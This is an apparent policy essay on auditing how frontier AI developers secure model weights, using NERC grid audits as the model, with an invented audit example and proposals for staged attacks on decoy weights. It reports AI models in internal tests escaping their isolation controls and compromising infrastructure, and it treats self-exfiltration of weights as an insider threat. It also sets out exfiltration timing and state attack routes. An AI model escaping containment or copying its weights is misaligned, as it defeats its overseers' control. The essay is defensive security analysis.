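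Comparing utilities by how often they are audited would be less reliable because regional entities audit riskier utilities more often. NERC could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of several similar utilities to audit early. NERC's *ERO Assessment Compliance Filing* (2025) proposes performance measures that include how often audits cover the year's priority requirements and whether regional entities review utilities' internal controls. These measures would help FERC judge how well the regional entities do their work, but they would not give an estimate of the failures everyone missed.

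### The case for audits

NERC designed compliance audits to check that utilities have the required controls and maintain them, so it is somewhat unfair to criticise an audit for failing to find a contractor's open server. The check is useful because many intruders rely on old passwords, unpatched software and forgotten accounts. An auditor with good records can tell whether a utility deals with these consistently, at modest cost and without endangering live equipment.

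The prospect of an audit may improve security more than the audit itself. Auditors visit a utility for a week or two every few years and examine a few dozen devices, while its own staff can check every device every month. According to the grid expert in *Compliance Cautions*, utilities often spend a year preparing for an audit. If they find and repair hundreds of failures while preparing, audits have improved security even when the auditors find nothing, and a low share of failures discovered by audit would suggest that audits are working.

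Utilities also have good reasons to report what they find. When Stevens and colleagues wrote, NERC could fine a utility up to $1 million a day for a violation and had recently fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations. Minor lapses are usually treated far more gently. ReliabilityFirst resolved about 78 per cent of the violations it processed in the first seven months of 2026 through its two most lenient procedures. NERC also reports that, over the five years to mid-2025, utilities finished about 80 per cent of completed repairs within six months of reporting the problem.

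The grid expert was less convinced that the incentives work. He argued that a utility that goes beyond the standards may discover violations it would otherwise have missed, and that NERC can fine it even if it reports them. A cautious manager might prefer not to look. Lenient treatment of minor cases weakens this objection, but a utility that suspects a serious problem may still have a reason not to investigate. PG&E, for example, reported its own violation and still paid $2.7 million.

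Compliance can also lapse between audits. Stevens and colleagues describe organisations that do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. The retailer Target passed a payment card audit in September 2013 and suffered a huge data breach two months later. CIP audits offer some protection against such lapses because utilities must produce dated records from the whole audit period.

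The argument that audits deter failures is most convincing for failures an auditor would probably notice. A utility that expects an audit has a strong reason to check its patch dates and the accounts of departed employees. It has much less reason to keep logs for more than 90 days or to look for its data on a contractor's network, because the auditor probably won't ask about either.

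## Auditing the protection of AI model weights

A trained AI model is largely a set of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Leading developers usually keep the weights secret and let customers use the model only through computers that the developer or a partner controls. A thief who copied the weights could run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reported no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. But security varied between companies, and AI data centres might be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

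Lawmakers have begun to ask the largest developers how they protect model weights. Their rules are much less detailed than the CIP standards, but one will soon require a yearly audit.

### What the laws and proposals require

Three US states have laws that put their main duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires frameworks and audits from January 2028. In each state, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. (For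 California, this follows the summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).)

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for private audits. All five cover weight security, but they differ in what an outsider sees and has to decide.

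| Rule or proposal | Evidence an outsider sees | What the outsider must conclude |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The published framework | Nothing, as there is no compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | The published framework, which must go into detail but may have redactions | Nothing, as there is no compulsory audit; the attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework |
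| Illinois, SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whether the developer "substantially complied", where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are |
| EU code of practice | A confidential report from the developer, with any available outside security reviews | No set finding; the developer must justify its own view that the risk is acceptable |
| Brundage and colleagues | Confidential records, systems and interviews, depending on the level of the audit | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet its policies, the law and best practice |

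The Illinois audit is the closest to the audit a utility faces. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

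The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor can test a promise to encrypt weights or to review access every quarter, but there is little to test in a promise of "appropriate access controls". Utilities also set some of their own terms, but they can't change the 24-hour and 35-day deadlines that NERC sets. Under the Illinois law, auditors are also expected to have worked with specialists in frontier model safety, but the law does not mention computer security specialists.

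New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition lists theft of weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has used the stolen copy may therefore not have to report it.

Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires substantially equivalent audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation", might eventually become such a law. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill, which was introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026.

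The European code is more specific about security. A developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. It keeps a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and runs background checks on people who might obtain access. At least every six months, it checks which people and programs have permission to access the weights. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

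The developer describes all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. But the code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and for staged attacks "as appropriate". A developer that trusts its own staff could therefore decide it needs no outside reviewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

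Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must trust the company. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A CIP audit would probably rank near level 2, since auditors see confidential records and question staff but depend on lists that the utility compiles.

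*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take the choice of standard away from developers. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

### RAND's security levels

None of the three state laws specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The usual scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND. It defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

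The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Irregular describes the recommended benchmarks for each level as preliminary. They are expert judgements about which defences would be enough, so confirming that a developer has all the defences for level 4 does not measure how often a state would fail to steal the weights.

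The levels have come into wider use since 2024. The EU code names the RAND report as guidance that developers can compare their measures with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is preparing a standard for level 5, with more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. A first version of such a standard now exists and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware, so that developers could still reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of its requirements imitate government security, because private companies may be unable to do enough alone.

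RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal that know-how. It is spread over code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. An auditor can more easily check how well a developer protects its weights, because weights are files that the auditor can count.

### What outsiders have published

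*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment that covers weight security, grades published frameworks and does not test systems. One developer had promised controls that would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The graders gave its framework zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained no figure for checking the promise. A developer could raise such a grade by rewriting its framework without changing its systems.

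OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of hacking ability in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got round the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A brief independent investigation followed in August 2026, cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, a narrower scope than an assessment of whether an outsider could copy OpenAI's weights.

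Some assessments may not be public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant confidential access through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Developers have a better reason to keep security findings secret than most other findings, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help a thief. But this secrecy leaves customers and legislators having to trust a summary that the developer helped to edit.

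### A utility-style audit of one developer

An invented example shows what a CIP-style audit would involve. A developer has one leading model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, so a full copy takes up two terabytes. The model runs on 12,000 servers in four data centres. In its framework, the developer has promised to register every copy, remove access within 24 hours of a departure, review all access every six months and block unneeded outbound connections.

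The auditors begin with lists (Level 1) and then request evidence on selected items (Level 2), as they would with NERC's Evidence Request Tool.

| Population | Level 1 request | Level 2 request | What the auditors examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 stored copies, including backups, versions saved during training and compressed versions | Register with each copy's location, owner and dates | Storage system's own record, encryption settings, proof of deletion | All 240 |
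| 12,000 servers that can read the weights | List with location and software version | Running software, open ports and administrator logins on a past date | 33 at random and 20 chosen for risk |
| 180 people with access, and 45 who left during the year | Name, employer, role, reason for access, dates | Approval, background check, log of removal | All 45 leavers and 29 of the others |
| 900 AI agents and other software accounts | Purpose, human owner, permissions, model version | Permissions on a past date, log of actions for one week | 29 at random and every account that can read the weights |
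| 60 outbound network paths | Firewall and cloud routing files, with the reason for each path | Traffic log with volumes and destinations | All 60 |

AI agents need to be on the list because they may hold permissions that nobody deliberately gave them, and because OpenAI's models have already gotten past the controls around them. The European code treats a model copying its own weights as a form of insider threat, a problem that utilities' auditors don't face with equipment such as electrical transformers.

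The key server's log would probably be the most useful record. The developer encrypts the stored weights, so a machine has to request a key from this server before it can load them, and the server records each request. The auditors can use software to compare a whole year of requests with the list of servers. The comparison should reveal any unlisted machine that has used a key, which a sample drawn from the list could not do because it would include only listed machines.

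The auditors might then report the following.

| What they find | How they find it | Likely finding | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unregistered copies, one of them a compressed version that a researcher made for a test | Search of the storage system for very large files | Potential noncompliance | High, because nobody was watching these copies |
| A contractor who kept access for three days after leaving | Personnel dates compared with the login server's log | Potential noncompliance | Low, unless someone used the account |
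| A coding agent that inherited an engineer's permission to read the weights | Key requests compared with the list of accounts | Potential noncompliance | High, if an outsider could feed the agent instructions |
| A rule that lets servers send data to any internet address, with "software updates" as the reason | Firewall files | Area of concern, or potential noncompliance if the auditors decide that the access is unneeded | High |
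| A manager who approved all 900 software accounts in 12 minutes | Times in the review record | Area of concern | Unknown |

A competent developer would want to know about all five, and fixing them would block some of the easier ways to reach the weights. The audit would still miss a copy that someone had split into small encrypted pieces with innocent names. It would also miss weights that a thief read from a server's memory after the server had legitimately obtained the key. If a contractor had taken a copy to its own network, as PG&E's contractor did with equipment records, the audit would miss that too, because the copy would not be in the developer's storage system.

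The auditors can also use the size of the file to check how quickly someone could copy the weights out. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so a thief could send them over an unwatched connection of one gigabit a second in about four and a half hours. If the model's answers to customers leave the data centres at a total of six gigabits a second, a thief who hid the weights in this traffic and raised the total by only 1 per cent would need about three days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to less than 19 hours. Limits on outbound traffic can slow a thief down, but they help only if someone notices the extra traffic within hours or days. The auditors could test whether the alarm works and how often staff respond to it.

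### What carries over from the grid

AI auditors could easily copy the use of common evidence requests. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations for the most advanced models. One workbook could serve all of them, and a regulator could compare their answers. Without it, a developer might have to describe the same servers differently to an Illinois auditor, the AI Office and a large customer.

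A verified inventory may work better for weights than for grid equipment, because a program can search a storage system for large files overnight, while NERC's auditors can visit only a few substations. But the search has to cover every system where a researcher could put a file, including rented cloud storage and the machines of partners that run the model for customers.

Dated records and independent logs would work almost the same way in an audit of model weight protection, as the contractor's late removal in the example shows. For a yearly audit, the developer would have to keep such logs for at least a year, longer than the 90 days that CIP-007 allows for login records.

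Evidence from an AI developer's audit would need stricter handling than evidence from a utility's. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a completed workbook would learn where each copy of the weights is, who can reach it and which connections lead out, so the auditors' computers would become a target. The Illinois rule that lets a developer keep the material on its premises reduces this danger. But it also makes later review of the auditor's conclusions, which NERC does for a selection of regional audits, more difficult. The reviewer would have to go to the developer and work from the same protected files.

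### Where the comparison fails

A developer can't recall a stolen copy of its model, whereas a utility can restore power after an attack. If the chance of theft were 1 per cent each month, the chance of at least one theft in two years would be about 21 per cent. The harm may shrink as newer models overtake the stolen one, and the European code lifts its security duties for a model less capable than one anyone can already download. But a stolen leading model could cause harm before others overtake it.

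AI developers also change their systems much faster than utilities do. A regional entity gives 270 days' notice of an audit, so a developer that updates its software every week would make about 38 updates before the auditors arrived. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings state the conditions on which they depend, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the example, the conclusion about outbound paths could lapse as soon as the developer opened a new data centre.

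There are far fewer AI developers than utilities, too few to estimate how often defences fail. If ten developers went a year without a theft, that would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 26 per cent for each. This assumes that the risks are equal and independent and that the developers would notice every theft. They might not, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

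The largest difference is the attacker's skill. A state agency may know of secret software flaws, which patch records don't cover. It may recruit an engineer who passed every background check, or threaten the engineer's relatives abroad. It may tamper with equipment before delivery to the data centre. The auditor can check that the developer assessed its suppliers but can't easily tell whether someone altered a chip at the factory. These methods are expensive. Few utilities would be worth the expense, but a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might be.

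### The case for starting anyway

Audits of how developers protect model weights shouldn't be postponed just because they can't stop the best attackers. If a developer has left a copy of its weights on an unwatched server, even a state has no reason to use a secret software flaw to steal them. An audit that gets such openings closed would protect against criminals and careless insiders, and might force states to use methods that are more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

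More ambitious defences also depend on the developer having an accurate list of its weights. Special hardware can protect only the copies that developers put inside it, and testers who imitate a spy need to know which systems to attack.

Outside pressure may also be necessary. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies invest too little in security because much of the harm from a theft or sabotage would fall on others. A company that spends heavily on security is also at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A compulsory audit would address the second problem if it held every leading developer to the same standard. Because there are so few of these companies, auditors could examine each one far more thoroughly than NERC's regional entities can examine hundreds of utilities.

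Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers and auditors have about a year to work out what evidence to collect. If they don't borrow a tested method, auditors may only review policy documents.

### The case that audits would create false confidence

An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer had substantially complied with a framework designed to stop criminals. A newspaper, customer or minister might take this to mean that the weights were safe from China or Russia. The redacted version could make this mistake more likely if the developer had removed the passages identifying the attackers it considered.

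The developer would have reasons to encourage the generous reading. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies win customers, attract investment and defend themselves in court, and they present these benefits as a reason to take part. A clean report would be valuable for the same reasons even if the auditor had asked easy questions, so developers might choose auditors who ask such questions, despite the Illinois ban on payments that depend on the result. This is why Brundage and colleagues also want a public body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

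A clean audit could do more harm than a misleading headline if a developer used it to justify a riskier decision, such as training a model that would be very dangerous if its weights were stolen. Without the audit, the developer's managers might have remained uncertain and waited. Preparing for the audit could also take engineers away from building stronger defences, as keeping patch records does at utilities.

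Nobody has evidence from AI developers on which effect would be larger. But the danger of false confidence comes mainly from how the conclusion is worded, and regulators can control that. They could require each audit report to state which RAND level the auditors tested against and which attackers they did not consider. The case for starting seems stronger with that requirement. A yearly certificate of substantial compliance that lacked these details could easily be worse than admitting that nobody has checked whether a developer could resist an attack by a state.

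### What a stronger audit would have to add

An auditor first needs a standard that the developer did not write. RAND's levels could serve as the scale, and a government could decide which level a model needs based on the damage the model could do. The auditor would then check specific measures, such as a limit on the number of people who can copy the weights, or a rule that two of them must approve each copy.

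Auditors would have to replace yearly visits with continuous checks on the things that change most. The auditor's software could receive the key server's log and the firewall files every day and raise an alarm when an unlisted machine or a new outbound path appears. It should only receive these records and be unable to change the developer's systems, because thieves could otherwise use it as another way in.

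Developers would also have to tell a regulator, in confidence, about every known or suspected theft of weights and every near miss, even if no one was hurt. With only a handful of companies, there would be few cases, but auditors could learn from them which controls had failed.

Better hardware could replace some of the paperwork. In remote attestation, a chip in each server produces a signed statement of which software is running, and the key server releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. An auditor could then spend less time on individual servers and more on the approved list, the key server and the chip's design. The auditor would also have to trust the chip's maker, which a state might attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls defence against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes hardware that would enforce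 the protection of weights where current secure chips are not strong enough.

The most important addition would be staged attacks, like those on banks and nuclear plants. The testers should target a decoy, because a copy of the real weights on their computers would create a new risk. The developer could fill a file of the same size and format with random numbers, protect it exactly like the real weights, and challenge the testers to move it to an outside computer. As in the bank tests, the security staff would not know in advance. The auditors would record how much of the file the testers removed before anyone noticed. The developer would also need to load the decoy on some working servers, because a decoy in storage would not test whether a thief could read weights from a server's memory.

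Testers can imitate part of a state's advantage if they get a leg-up, as bank testers do. If they have no secret flaw to get them through the firewall, the developer can give them control of a server behind it. They can also start with an engineer's login, as a recruited insider would, or with a server on which the developer has installed altered software, as a corrupt supplier might. These tests show whether the failure of one defence would expose the weights, but not what would happen if a state had an insider, a secret flaw and an altered chip at the same time.

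Time and the law would limit these tests, as they do tests on banks. The European code does suggest periodic tests of employees' integrity, so a tester could pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for access. Government agencies with secret knowledge of foreign methods could make the attacks more realistic, but they may be reluctant to use their best techniques where a company's staff could record them. If the testers failed, the auditors could report where the testers started, what they tried and how long they spent, but could not certify that a determined state would fail too.
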